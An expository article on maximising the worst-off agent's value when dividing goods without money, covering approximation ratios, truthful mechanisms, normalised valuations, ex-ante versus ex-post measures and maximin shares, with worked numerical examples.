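# Approximating the best outcome for the worst-off agent when goods are divided without money

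## The problem of dividing goods for the worst-off agent

Egalitarian allocation is the problem of dividing goods among several people so that the worst-off person does as well as possible. It belongs to fair division, a field that began with the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus's work in the 1940s and now spans economics, mathematics and computer science. The people value the goods differently, and in the version treated here no money changes hands. Under these conditions the best division often cannot be achieved, either because finding it takes too much computation or because people have a reason to lie about their values. Much of the theory therefore deals with approximation, that is, how large a fraction of the best possible result a workable procedure can guarantee.

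### Agents, goods and lotteries

*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) presents the standard model, which has *n* agents and *m* goods. Each agent *i* has a valuation vᵢ, a function that assigns a non-negative number to every bundle of goods and zero to the empty bundle. Most of the theory assumes that valuations are additive, meaning that an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it. A table of these values, with one row per agent and one column per good, then describes the whole problem. Additivity excludes cases such as a left shoe that is worth something only with the right one, or a second piano that is worth less than the first.

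An allocation gives every good to exactly one agent, so it is a list of bundles (A₁, …, Aₙ) that do not overlap and together contain all the goods. This definition fits goods that cannot be divided, such as a piano or a kidney. For goods that can be divided, such as land or computing time, a fractional allocation gives each agent *i* a fraction f(i, g) of each good *g*, and the fractions of each good add up to 1. If agent *i* is additive, her value for her share is the sum of f(i, g) · vᵢ(g) over all goods.

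The same table can also describe the division of indivisible goods, such as pianos, if f(i, g) is the probability that agent *i* receives good *g* in a lottery over whole allocations. Her expected value is the sum, over all possible bundles, of her value for the bundle times the probability that she draws it. Because her valuation is additive, this sum can be regrouped by good, so that each good contributes vᵢ(g) times the total probability that she receives it, which is f(i, g). An additive agent's expected value from the lottery therefore equals her value for the corresponding fractional allocation, as Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026) explain in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*. Every fractional allocation arises from some lottery, since one can draw the owner of each good separately with the stated probabilities. Without additivity the equivalence can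 fail, because an agent's expected value may depend on which goods she receives together. For example, a lottery that gives someone the left shoe half of the time and the right shoe half of the time is worthless to her if she never gets both in the same draw.

Many different lotteries correspond to one fractional allocation, and their outcomes can be very different. Suppose that two agents each have a half chance at each of two equally valuable goods. If a separate coin flip decides who gets each good, each agent has a one in four chance of getting nothing. If a single flip decides who gets which good, each agent always gets one. Economists say that the two lotteries are equally good ex ante, because the expected values before the draw are the same, and that the second is better ex post, judged by the allocation that the draw produces.

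### The objective

The egalitarian welfare of an allocation is the value its worst-off agent receives, the smallest of v₁(A₁), …, vₙ(Aₙ). The optimal egalitarian welfare, OPT, is the largest egalitarian welfare of any feasible allocation. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) formulates it equivalently as the highest value for which some allocation gives every agent at least that much.

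For example, Ann, Ben and Cal inherit a piano, a clock and a rug, and each divides 10 points among the three goods.

| | Piano | Clock | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cal | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Each good can go to any of three heirs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 allocations. In 21 of them somebody gets no good at all, and the egalitarian welfare is zero. The other six give one good to each heir:

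| Ann gets | Ben gets | Cal gets | Values (Ann, Ben, Cal) | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | Clock | Rug | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Piano | Rug | Clock | 4, 4, 0 | 0 |
| Clock | Piano | Rug | 3, 2, 4 | 2 |
| Clock | Rug | Piano | 3, 4, 6 | 3 |
| Rug | Piano | Clock | 3, 2, 0 | 0 |
| Rug | Clock | Piano | 3, 4, 6 | 3 |

OPT is 4. All three heirs' totals are 10, so it makes no difference here whether one counts points or shares of each heir's total. When totals differ, the choice affects what an approximation means.

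If the heirs could split the goods, or agreed to judge a lottery by its expected values, they could do slightly better. Cal would get 20/29 of the piano, Ann would get the other 9/29 and 28/29 of the rug, and Ben would get the clock and the last 1/29 of the rug. Each heir would then have a value of 120/29, about 4.14, and no fractional allocation has a higher minimum. But Cal's share consists only of a chance at the piano, so any lottery that carries out this division leaves Cal with nothing with probability 9/29. The optimum for expected values differs from the optimum for whole goods, and a guarantee against one need not be a guarantee against the other.

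Concern for the worst-off has a philosophical precedent in John Rawls's difference principle, which requires inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*). The connection is loose, because Rawls was choosing among economic systems for a whole society, not dividing a fixed stock of goods. Aziz, Chen and colleagues (2015), who study lotteries over goods in *Egalitarianism of Random Assignment Mechanisms*, similarly describe their work as following the spirit of his idea.

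Computer scientists came to the same objective through machine scheduling, where machines correspond to agents and jobs to goods, and the aim is to keep the machine that finishes first busy for as long as possible. According to *Santa Claus meets Makespan and Matroids* (2023), the popular name, the Santa Claus problem, comes from Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko, who pictured Santa handing out presents to make the least happy child as happy as possible. According to the ICS Theory Group's *The Santa Claus Problem* (2006), a child in their version may put any value on any present, but their algorithm covers only the case in which each present has the same value for every child who wants it. *On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness* (Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna, 2009) uses the name only for that special case, and usage still varies.

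Two other objectives are common. Maximising the sum of values yields 14 points, for instance by giving Cal the piano and Ben the other two goods, but leaves Ann with nothing. Maximising the product of values, which economists call Nash welfare, picks one of the allocations worth 3, 4 and 6, where Ann loses one point and Cal gains two.

Fair division also has criteria that an allocation either meets or fails, and four of them are very common. An allocation is proportional if, with *n* agents, nobody values her own bundle at less than 1/*n* of her total for all the goods. It is envy-free if no agent values another agent's bundle above her own. It is envy-free up to one good, or EF1, if any envy towards another agent would disappear if some single good were removed from that agent's bundle. The fourth criterion is that each agent receives at least her maximin share, or MMS, which is the most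 she could secure by splitting the goods into *n* bundles and keeping the one she values least. The allocation worth 4 to each heir is proportional, since 4 is more than a third of 10. It is not envy-free, because Cal would rather have Ann's piano, but it is EF1, because Cal would not envy Ann's bundle without the piano. It also gives Ann, Ben and Cal more than their maximin shares, which are 3, 2 and 0.

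### Mechanisms and honest reports

So far the table of values has been common knowledge. In practice each agent knows only her own row, so whoever runs the division has to ask the agents for their values. A mechanism without money is a rule that turns the reported valuations into an allocation, or a lottery over allocations, without any payments.

Suppose that the heirs use the obvious mechanism, which collects the reports and chooses the allocation with the highest egalitarian welfare. If all three are honest, Cal gets the rug, worth 4 to him. If Cal instead claims that the piano is worth 10 to him and the other goods nothing, every allocation that denies him the piano appears to leave him with zero. The mechanism therefore gives him the piano, and he gains 2 points by lying. Ann's value falls from 4 to 3. The mechanism has maximised the minimum reported value, but the true minimum has dropped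 to three quarters of OPT.

*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) gives a more modern example. A company divides scarce GPU servers, machines for heavy computation, among its teams. A team with a slower but workable alternative claims to have none, and the manager cannot check. A fairness guarantee covers only the values that people report, so an honest team may end up worse off than one that exaggerates.

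A mechanism is truthful, or strategyproof, if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let Mᵢ(r) be the bundle that agent *i* receives when the reports are r. Truthfulness requires vᵢ(Mᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ vᵢ(Mᵢ(v′, r₋ᵢ)) for every true valuation vᵢ, every false report v′ and every combination r₋ᵢ of the other agents' reports. The condition is demanding, but it means that agents don't need to guess what the others will do.

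One truthful mechanism lets Ann choose a good, then Ben, and gives the last to Cal. Ann and Ben cannot gain by choosing against their own tastes, and Cal has no choice to make. With the values above, Ann takes the piano, and Ben, who likes the clock and the rug equally, takes either. If he takes the rug, Cal gets the clock, which he does not want, and the egalitarian welfare is zero although OPT is 4.

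Allowing lotteries widens the choice of mechanisms and introduces two standards of truthfulness. A universally truthful mechanism is a lottery over deterministic truthful mechanisms, so an agent cannot gain by misreporting even if she knows the result of the draw in advance. Drawing the picking order at random is an example. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if no agent can raise her expected value by misreporting, although a lie could pay off for some outcomes of the draw. Every universally truthful mechanism is truthful in expectation, but not conversely.

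The following mechanism for two people is truthful in expectation but not universally truthful. Dana and Eli are dividing a piano, a clock and a rug, which Dana values at 5, 3 and 2. The mechanism splits the goods into two bundles whose values, according to Dana's report, are as equal as possible. If she reports truthfully, one bundle is the piano and the other is the clock and the rug. The mechanism then tosses a coin, and Dana gets the bundle with the piano on heads and the other bundle on tails. Whatever she reports, she has a half chance at each good and an expected value of 5, so she cannot raise her expectation by lying. The mechanism ignores Eli's report, so he cannot gain by lying either. But if Dana knew that the coin would show heads, she could report 2, 5 and 3. The clock would then be one bundle, and she would get the other, the piano and the rug, which is worth 7 to her instead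 of 5.

The weaker standard gives a better result after the draw here, since an honest Dana gets exactly 5 whichever way the coin falls. However, it secures honesty only from agents who care about expected value and are indifferent to risk. It also leaves Dana with the same expected value from lying as from telling the truth. The extra freedom can matter a good deal. In auctions, where there are payments, Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009) proved in *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* that mechanisms of the weaker kind can achieve strictly more than universally truthful ones.

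### Why there is no money

Payments would ease the heirs' difficulty. The mechanism could charge Cal for the piano, which would discourage him from exaggerating, and give the proceeds to Ann to make up for her loss. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is a general payment scheme for maximising the sum of values. It chooses the allocation with the highest reported total and sets payments that make honesty optimal. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020), in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, note that with general valuations it is the only truthful mechanism that maximises the sum, and that it needs the payments. They add that without money, the gains from an efficient allocation cannot be evened out afterwards, so the allocation itself has to be fair.

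Payments cannot be used in many settings. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) lists ethical objections (as in political decisions), legal objections (as in organ donation), and the difficulty of arranging secure payments online. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) makes it a crime to transfer a human organ for transplantation in return for "valuable consideration", with a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both. It exempts paired donation, in which donors who do not match their own patients give to each other's patients.

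School places are allocated without money on principle. A city could auction seats at its most popular public school, but bids would reflect parents' wealth as well as children's needs, and free schooling exists partly to break the link between wealth and education. The case against payments is weaker for inheritance, where heirs may buy one another out, and many do. Still, an heir without savings cannot bid for the piano however much she wants it, and a mechanism without payments puts her on the same footing as a richer brother.

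### Two ways to fall short

A procedure may miss OPT because OPT is hard to compute. The heirs had 27 allocations to check, but ten heirs with thirty goods would have 10³⁰. Algorithms can often avoid checking every case, but there is good reason to think that none can find OPT quickly for every instance when goods must stay whole. That problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all instances would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. According to *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Bezáková and Dani proved in 2005 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of OPT above one half is also NP-hard.

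The other obstacle is that the values are private, which would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. Procaccia and Tennenholtz isolated this obstacle in a problem without goods. People live along a street, and a planner wants to place a library to minimize the longest walk anyone has to it. The best site is easy to compute because it is halfway between the two outermost homes. But the person at one end can pull the library closer by claiming to live farther out. Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed that, without payments, the best guarantee a deterministic truthful rule can give is a longest walk at most twice the optimum, and that randomized truthful rules can improve this factor to 3/2 but no further.

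For goods, the two obstacles, computational difficulty and private information, can be separated in the same way. Aziz and colleagues point out that when goods are divisible, or when allocations are judged by expected value, a linear program (an optimisation over linear constraints) finds the optimum quickly. Any shortfall of a truthful mechanism from that fractional optimum is therefore due to private information alone. When goods are indivisible and the rule is deterministic, both obstacles are present.

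## What it means to approximate the optimum

When a rule cannot reach OPT, researchers usually report the fraction of OPT that it is certain to reach. Two papers can both do this and mean different things, because they may disagree about what counts as the optimum, about the units of value, and about when to judge a lottery. An instance with two agents and two goods brings out most of the differences. Agent 1 values goods *a* and *b* at 60 and 40, and agent 2 values them at 90 and 10. There are four ways to hand out the goods whole:

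| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Values (agent 1, agent 2) | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | 60, 10 | 10 |
| *b* | *a* | 40, 90 | 40 |
| both | nothing | 100, 0 | 0 |
| nothing | both | 0, 100 | 0 |

With whole goods, then, OPT is 40.

### Fractions, factors and the worst case

Let W(A, v) stand for the egalitarian welfare of allocation A when the agents' valuations are v, and let J(v) be the allocation that a rule J produces. On the instance v, the rule scores

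W(J(v), v) / OPT(v).

The approximation ratio of J is the infimum of this score over a class of instances, the largest number that the score never drops below. Suppose the rule lets agent 1 pick a good and gives agent 2 the other. Agent 1 picks *a*, agent 2 is left with a good she values at 10, and the rule scores 10/40, or 1/4. This one instance proves that the rule's approximation ratio is at most 1/4. (If agent 2's values were 100 and 0, the score would be 0, so the true ratio is even lower.) Proving a lower bound on the ratio is harder than proving an upper bound, because the argument must cover every instance in the class.

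Many papers invert the fraction. Feldman, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Proportionally Fair Makespan Approximation*, call a mechanism a β-approximation, for β ≥ 1, if β times the worst-off agent's value is at least OPT on every instance. A fraction of 1/4 is then a factor of 4. Factors are natural when the objective is to be minimized, as in the library problem, where a bad rule produces a longest walk several times the optimum. Converting between the two forms is easy, but an upper bound on the fraction is a limit that no rule can beat, whereas an upper bound on the factor is a guarantee that some rule achieves. O(1/*n*) in one paper may therefore be an impossibility result, and O(*n*) in another a guarantee. For the egalitarian welfare of goods, the fraction is probably handier, since a rule that guarantees nothing scores 0 instead of infinity.

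The approximation ratio depends on the class of instances as well as the formula. If the class contains instances with any number of agents, a rule that guarantees only 1/*n* of OPT for *n* agents has a ratio of 0, because *n* can be arbitrarily large. Researchers therefore usually fix *n*, take the worst case over all instances with that many agents, and report the result as a function of *n*. Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara (2024) do this in *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, and they note that some work also lets the result depend on the number of goods.

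The price of fairness for a property of allocations, such as EF1, is OPT divided by the highest egalitarian welfare of any allocation with that property. Unlike an approximation ratio for a particular rule, it assumes that the rule selects the best such allocation. In the example, both ways of giving each agent one good are EF1. One of them reaches 40, so the price of EF1 is 40/40 = 1, and requiring EF1 does not lower the best achievable egalitarian welfare. A rule that guarantees only EF1 could still choose the other allocation and leave agent 2 with 10. The price of fairness therefore bounds what the best rule satisfying the property can do, and a particular rule may do much worse.

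### Whole goods or split goods

If the agents may split the goods, the worst-off agent can get more than 40. Agent 1 takes all of *b* and a third of *a*, which is worth 40 + 20 = 60 to her, and agent 2 takes the other two thirds of *a*, which agent 2 also values at 60.

No division does better, because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds a weighted average of them. The egalitarian welfare is therefore at most 0.6 times agent 1's value plus 0.4 times agent 2's. With these weights, good *a* adds 36 to the average whoever gets it, since 0.6 × 60 = 0.4 × 90. Good *b* adds 24 if it goes to agent 1 and only 4 if it goes to agent 2, so the average cannot exceed 36 + 24 = 60. In *On the Max-Min Fair Stochastic Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, Kawase and Sumita (2020) use the same principle in an algorithm that finds good lotteries by repeatedly maximising weighted sums of the agents' values.

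If each agent gets half of each good, both end up with 50. Measured against the optimum for split goods, this equal split scores 50/60, or about 0.83. Measured against the optimum for whole goods, it scores 50/40, or 1.25. A score above 1 means that the rule could use an option that the benchmark excluded, in this case splitting goods.

The gap between the two benchmarks can be arbitrarily large. Kawase and Sumita give the example of a single good that one agent values at 2 and another at 3. One agent must go without it, so the optimum for whole goods is 0. But a lottery that gives the good to the first agent with probability 3/5 and to the second with probability 2/5 has an expected value of 6/5 for each agent.

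Aziz and colleagues use the more demanding benchmark, the best that any randomised allocation can do, arguing that fairness in expectation is easier to achieve with lotteries than without. This suits the randomised mechanisms they study. For a deterministic rule, the same benchmark combines the loss from private information with the loss from having to allocate goods whole. The best whole-goods allocation in the example scores only 40/60, or 2/3, against it, even though no deterministic rule could do better. The fairest way to isolate the loss from private information is to compare the mechanism with a planner who knows the true values and can use lotteries only if the mechanism can.

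### Whose units count

If we multiply agent 2's values by ten, *a* is worth 900 to her and *b* is worth 100. Her preferences, including those among lotteries, stay the same. But giving *a* to agent 1 and *b* to agent 2 now produces values of 60 and 100, while the opposite allocation still leaves agent 1 with 40. OPT therefore rises to 60, and the optimal allocation no longer gives agent 2 the good she values most. She gets *b* instead, which is a tenth of her total value.

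Maximising egalitarian welfare in raw units thus favours people who report small numbers. The lottery in Kawase and Sumita's example gives better odds to the agent who values the good less. Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, give a more extreme example, in which ten goods are each worth 1 to one agent and a billion to the other. Maximising the minimum gives nine of the ten goods to the first agent. They also point out that Nash welfare, the product of the agents' values, is the only objective in a large family that includes the sum and the minimum whose best allocation stays the same when an agent's numbers are rescaled.

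The usual remedy is to count shares instead of units. For an allocation p, Aziz and colleagues define the egalitarian value EV(p, v) as the smallest fraction of her own total value that any agent receives. The optimal egalitarian value, OEV(v), is the highest egalitarian value of any allocation, with lotteries allowed. A mechanism J then achieves the ratio

aar(J, v) = EV(J(v), v) / OEV(v)

on the instance v, and it guarantees guar(J), the infimum of aar(J, v) over all valuations. With agent 2's values at 90 and 10 or at 900 and 100, giving her *a* and agent 1 *b* produces shares of 0.9 and 0.4, so the egalitarian value is 0.4. The reverse allocation produces shares of 0.1 and 0.6. The first allocation wins under both sets of numbers.

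We can get the same result by keeping raw welfare and restricting the class to normalised instances, in which every agent has the same total value. Raw welfare then equals the egalitarian value times a constant, which cancels in the ratio. Celine and colleagues make this assumption when they calculate prices of fairness, setting every total to 1.

The two measures can give different scores to the same rule. Suppose the rule is the equal split and agent 2's values are 90*k* and 10*k*. Each good's share of her total value is the same for every *k*, so the rule always scores 50/60 in terms of egalitarian value. In raw welfare, the optimum for split goods is 60 when *k* is 1, 93.75 when *k* is 10 and about 99.3 when *k* is 100, because agent 2 needs ever smaller pieces of *a*. The equal split still leaves agent 1 with 50, so its score falls from 0.83 to 0.53 to 0.503. The score approaches 1/2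 as *k* grows but never reaches it, which is why the definition of the approximation ratio needs an infimum rather than a minimum.

Normalising makes the problem no easier for algorithms that know the true values and allocate whole goods. Suppose agent 2's total is 1,000 and agent 1's is 100. Add a third agent and a new good *c*, which is the only good the third agent values. The third agent values *c* at 1,000, agent 1 at 900 and agent 2 at nothing, so all three totals are now 1,000. Any allocation that gives every agent something they value must give *c* to the third agent, which leaves the original problem and its optimum of 60. The same construction works for any instance, so an algorithm that achieves some fraction of OPT on all normalised instances can achieve it on all the others too, after one agent is added. The construction fails when goods can be split, because the third agent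 could then be satisfied with a small share of *c*.

Normalising can matter a great deal when a rule must also meet other conditions. Feldman and colleagues study proportional mechanisms with payments, in which each agent's value for her own bundle minus her payment is at least the average, over all agents' bundles, of her value for the bundle minus the payment attached to it. They prove that suitable payments exist exactly when the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles is at least the average of their total values for all the goods. Suppose that agent 1 values only *a*, at 1, while agent 2 values *a* at 10 and *b* at 1. The only allocation that gives both agents positive value has a sum of 2, but their total values are 1 and 11, with an average of 6. A proportional mechanism must therefore leave one agent with value 0, although OPT is 1. If agent 2's values are rescaled to add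 up to 1, the same allocation has a sum of 12/11 and the average is 1, so it meets the condition. Feldman and colleagues show that no proportional mechanism guarantees any positive fraction of OPT on unrestricted instances, while one achieves OPT exactly on normalised instances.

Which measure is better depends on where the numbers come from. If the agents are machines and the values are minutes of running time, all the numbers share a unit, and rescaling one machine's numbers would be an error. People's valuations have no such shared unit. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects reasons for normalising them, including scale invariance, the appeal of guaranteeing each person a share of the most she could have had, and strategic reasons. If the rule maximises the smallest reported value without normalising, agent 1 can divide her numbers by ten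 and report 6 and 4. The rule then gives her *a*, which she values at 60, and leaves agent 2 with 10. Normalising the reports undoes this lie but does not make the rule truthful, because agent 1 can still get *a* by reporting 100 and 0.

Another reason to normalise, which Aziz calls somewhat "self-serving", is that there is often little hope of proving a reasonable guarantee without it. He also records the objections that guarantees for normalised values cover only a restricted class of valuations, and that any measure of this kind compares one person's satisfaction with another's, which many economists refuse to do. Setting everyone's total to 1 still makes such a comparison, because it assumes that owning everything would be worth the same to each agent. That is doubtful if one heir needs the estate to live on and the other is rich.

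Aziz answers both objections by arguing that an approximation ratio implies a guarantee that involves no such comparison. For the minimum, suppose that an allocation achieves a fraction α of the optimal egalitarian value. Then no other allocation can give every agent more than 1/α times what she has, because its worst-off agent would have more than the optimum. The equal split achieves 5/6, so no division gives both agents more than 6/5 of what the equal split gives them, however their values are rescaled. Aziz states the guarantee more strongly, in terms of Pareto domination, which only requires an alternative to be better for one agent and no worse for the rest. His proof works for the sum of values, but the stronger version fails for the minimum, because an allocation can have the highest possible minimum and still waste goods that would have helped someone other than the worst-off agent.

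### Before the draw or after it

Kawase and Sumita define the egalitarian welfare of a lottery as the smallest expected value of any agent. They warn in a footnote that this differs from the expected minimum, which is found by taking the worst-off agent's value in each outcome and then averaging. Suppose the agents toss a fair coin to choose between the two allocations that give them one good each. Agent 1 gets 60 and agent 2 gets 10 in one allocation, and they get 40 and 90 in the other. Each agent's expected value is 50, but the worse-off agent gets 10 or 40, an average of 25.

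| Division | Expected values | Smallest expected value | Expected smallest value | Smallest value in the worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gets *b*, agent 2 gets *a*, for certain | 40, 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Coin toss between the two one-good-each allocations | 50, 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Coin toss for who takes both goods | 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 gets *b*, and also gets *a* with probability 1/3 | 60, 60 | 60 | 26.7 | 0 |

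The expected minimum can never exceed the smallest expected value, because in every draw the worst-off agent has no more than either agent has, and averaging over the draws preserves this. The expected minimum also cannot exceed OPT for whole goods, because the minimum in each draw does not. A planner who knows the values and judges by the expected minimum therefore gains nothing by using a lottery instead of the best whole allocation, whose minimum is 40. Judged by the smallest expected value, that allocation ranks last in the table and the lottery in the bottom row ranks first.

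The problem doesn't arise for the sum of values. In the coin toss the two totals are 70 and 130, and their average, 100, equals 50 + 50. Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, prove the general statement in a setting where the allocation is fixed and the worth of the goods is uncertain. In one of their examples, two fishers, Tina and Sam, share three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds yield 5 tons each for certain, while the third, which is unexplored, yields 1,000 tons with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. If Tina takes the two known grounds and Sam the unexplored one, both expect 10 tons. But Sam almost always catches nothing, so the expected minimum is only 0.1 tons. If each instead takes a known ground and Sam also takes the unexplored one, the smallest expected catch falls to 5 tons, but the expected minimum rises to 5. So the two standards can rank allocations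 in opposite orders even when the allocations themselves are not random.

The choice of measure also affects how far truthful rules appear to fall short of the optimum. In the library problem, Procaccia and Tennenholtz's limit of 3/2 for randomised truthful rules applies to the expected longest walk. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, instead measure the longest expected walk. They place the library at the leftmost or the rightmost reported home, with probability 1/2 each. Anyone living between those two homes then has an expected walk of half the distance between them, which is also the longest walk from the best possible site, the midpoint. The rule is truthful in expectation and, by this measure, exactly optimal. In the plane, they find that a truthful mechanism gets within a factor of 1.598 of the optimum for the longest expected walk, while none can do better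 than about 1.605 for the expected longest walk. As the number of dimensions grows, this difference vanishes, and no truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor much better than 2 by either measure.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen argue that the expected walk is the natural measure for mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, since such mechanisms already assume that people care about expected cost. This argument has some merit. A measure based on expected values also suits goods that are divided repeatedly, such as the time slots in a car-sharing scheme that Kawase and Sumita mention, where probabilities become shares of the week. It suits an inheritance less well, because a coin toss for the whole estate has the same expected value as an equal split, even though the loser gets nothing.

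Some authors set separate standards for before and after the draw. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, look for lotteries that are exactly envy-free in expectation and approximately envy-free in every allocation the draw can produce. They use "ex post" more strictly than Barak and Talgam-Cohen, who average over the draws. For egalitarian welfare, the stricter use corresponds to the last column of the table, where both the coin toss for the estate and the optimal lottery score 0. The guarantees of Aziz and colleagues concern only expected values, so a mechanism can have a good value of guar and still leave an agent with nothing in some draws.

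### When every score is zero, or zero over zero

If two heirs inherit one piano and cannot share it, every allocation has an egalitarian welfare of 0, and so does the optimum, so the ratio is 0/0. Celine and colleagues count this as 1, and they count a positive optimum divided by 0 as infinite. Barak and Talgam-Cohen adopt the matching convention for costs. Feldman and colleagues define approximation by an inequality, which gives the same result without division because β times 0 is at least 0. If 0/0 counted as 0, one such instance would reduce the approximation ratio of every rule to 0. The benchmark for split goods avoids this problem, provided that every agent values something, because each of *n* agents can always have 1/*n* of everything, so OEV is never below 1/*n*.

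An additive guarantee, which bounds the difference from OPT instead of the ratio, also avoids division by zero. Bezáková and Dani found an algorithm that gives every agent at least OPT minus the largest value any agent has for a single good. If two agents value each of 100 goods at 1, OPT is 50 and each agent gets at least 49, or 98 per cent of OPT. But if agent 1 values two goods at 60 and 40 and agent 2 values them at 90 and 10, OPT is 40 and the guarantee is 40 − 90 = −50. The guarantee is strong when there are many small goods and empty when a single good can be worth as much as OPT, which is what makes the problem hard. It also depends on the units of each agent's values. Multiplying agent 2's values by ten raises OPT to 60 but raises the largest single value to 900, so the guarantee falls to −840.

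A ratio can also fail by giving every candidate the same score. Aziz and colleagues observe that guar(J) is 0 for every deterministic mechanism J. If all agents value only the same good, a deterministic mechanism gives it to one of them and the rest get nothing, while a lottery would give each a 1/*n* chance. Even the rule that always finds the best whole-goods allocation scores 0, so guar with this benchmark does not distinguish good deterministic rules from bad ones. The whole-goods benchmark does, since the best such rule scores 1 against it.

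Aziz and colleagues concede that the instances behind their worst-case bounds are extreme and may seldom occur in practice, and they supplement the bounds with simulations. They draw the agents' rankings at random around a common reference ranking, using a parameter that sets how closely the rankings agree, from complete agreement to no correlation. They turn the rankings into numbers, either in equal steps or exponentially, and record the lowest and the average ratio. The averages describe typical behaviour only for agents who resemble the simulated ones.

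Another response is to change the benchmark, but this has a drawback. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2026), in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences*, study rules in which agents take turns picking a good in a prearranged order, and no agent is ever more than one turn ahead of another. Measured against the best allocation, every such order has an infinite approximation ratio. Suppose that agent 1 values two goods at 2 and 1, and agent 2 values only the first of them, at 3. If agent 1 picks first, she takes the good that agent 2 wants, and agent 2 ends up with 0 although OPT is 1. Normalising would not help, since each agent's values already sum to 3.

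Celine and colleagues therefore compare each order only with other picking orders that begin with the same first round. This makes the ratios finite, but all the balanced orders have the same ratio, so the new measure still does not separate them. The narrower benchmark also hides the original failure. In the example with two goods, the first round determines the whole allocation, so no permitted order does better. The ratio is 0/0, which counts as 1 even though agent 2 still has nothing.

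## How other fairness guarantees relate to the gap

Many procedures for dividing goods guarantee some form of fairness instead of an approximation ratio. Some of these guarantees also limit how far a division can fall below OPT, but others, including some of the best known, set no limit.

### Proportional divisions

A proportional allocation gives the worst-off agent a value of at least OPT/*n*. If agent *i* is the worst-off and values all the goods together at Vᵢ, she has at least Vᵢ/*n*, and OPT is at most Vᵢ because no allocation can give her more than that. The argument works for whole goods, for split goods and for lotteries judged by expected value, whether or not the valuations are normalised. Aziz and colleagues prove the version for shares in the same way, because every agent's share is at least 1/*n* and the optimal egalitarian value is at most 1.

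No better bound holds in general, even for Pareto-efficient allocations, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Suppose that agent 1 values only *n* goods, all equally. Each of the other *n* − 1 agents has 99 per cent of her value in a good that only she wants and 1 per cent in one of agent 1's goods, a different one for each agent. If the others take everything they like, agent 1 keeps a single good, exactly 1/*n* of her total. This allocation is proportional and Pareto efficient. But if the others gave up their 1 per cent, agent 1 would have everything she wants and each of them would still have 99 per cent of her total.

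An envy-free division of all the goods is also proportional. If agent *i* values no bundle above her own, her bundle is worth at least as much to her as the average of the *n* bundles, which is Vᵢ/*n*. The division therefore reaches at least OPT/*n*. Even with lotteries, however, envy-freeness cannot guarantee more than a fraction of OPT on the order of n^(−1/5).

If a proportional allocation exists, the allocation with the highest egalitarian value is also proportional, because its smallest share is at least as large as the smallest share in the proportional one. But if the goods cannot be divided, a proportional allocation may not exist, as when two heirs want one piano.

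### Maximin shares

The maximin share is the usual substitute for the proportional share when goods must stay whole. Aziz and colleagues note that the two shares coincide for fractional allocations, so the bound of 1/*n* carries over to goods that can be split. For whole goods, the bound no longer holds. Suppose agent 1 values two goods at 1 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 0 and 1. However either agent splits the goods into two bundles, one bundle is worth nothing to her, so both maximin shares are 0. Giving both goods to agent 1 satisfies both shares but leaves agent 2 with nothing, although OPT is 1.

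The example works because a maximin share measures what an agent could secure if everyone else had her tastes, so an agent who wants fewer than *n* goods has a share of 0. But OPT can be high because tastes differ. A truthful mechanism that guarantees a good fraction of every maximin share may therefore guarantee no positive fraction of OPT.

Maximising the smallest value also does not ensure that everyone gets her maximin share. Suppose that each of four goods is worth 10 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. The optimal allocation gives one good to agent 1 and three to agent 2, for values of 10 and 3. Agent 1's maximin share is 20, which she could secure by splitting the goods two and two, so she gets half of it.

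The conflict in this example comes from the units, since the best division gives each agent two goods when values are measured as shares of each agent's total. With two agents, normalising values in this way always removes the conflict. Suppose agent 1 splits the goods into the two bundles that define her maximin share, and agent 2 takes the one she prefers. Agent 2 gets at least half of her total, and agent 1 gets at least her maximin share, which is at most half of her own total. The two totals are equal after normalising, so OPT is at least agent 1's maximin share. Swapping the agents' roles shows that OPT is also at least agent 2's, so any allocation that achieves OPT gives both agents their maximin shares.

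With three agents the conflict returns, even though every row of this table adds up to 100:

| | Painting | Each of four chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 96 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 100 | 0 |

Agent 3 must get the painting, or the egalitarian welfare is 0. Dividing the four chairs between agents 1 and 2 is then the same as the previous problem. The best division gives one chair to agent 1 and three to agent 2, and OPT is 3. Agent 1's maximin share is still 20, because she could put the painting in one bundle and two chairs in each of the others.

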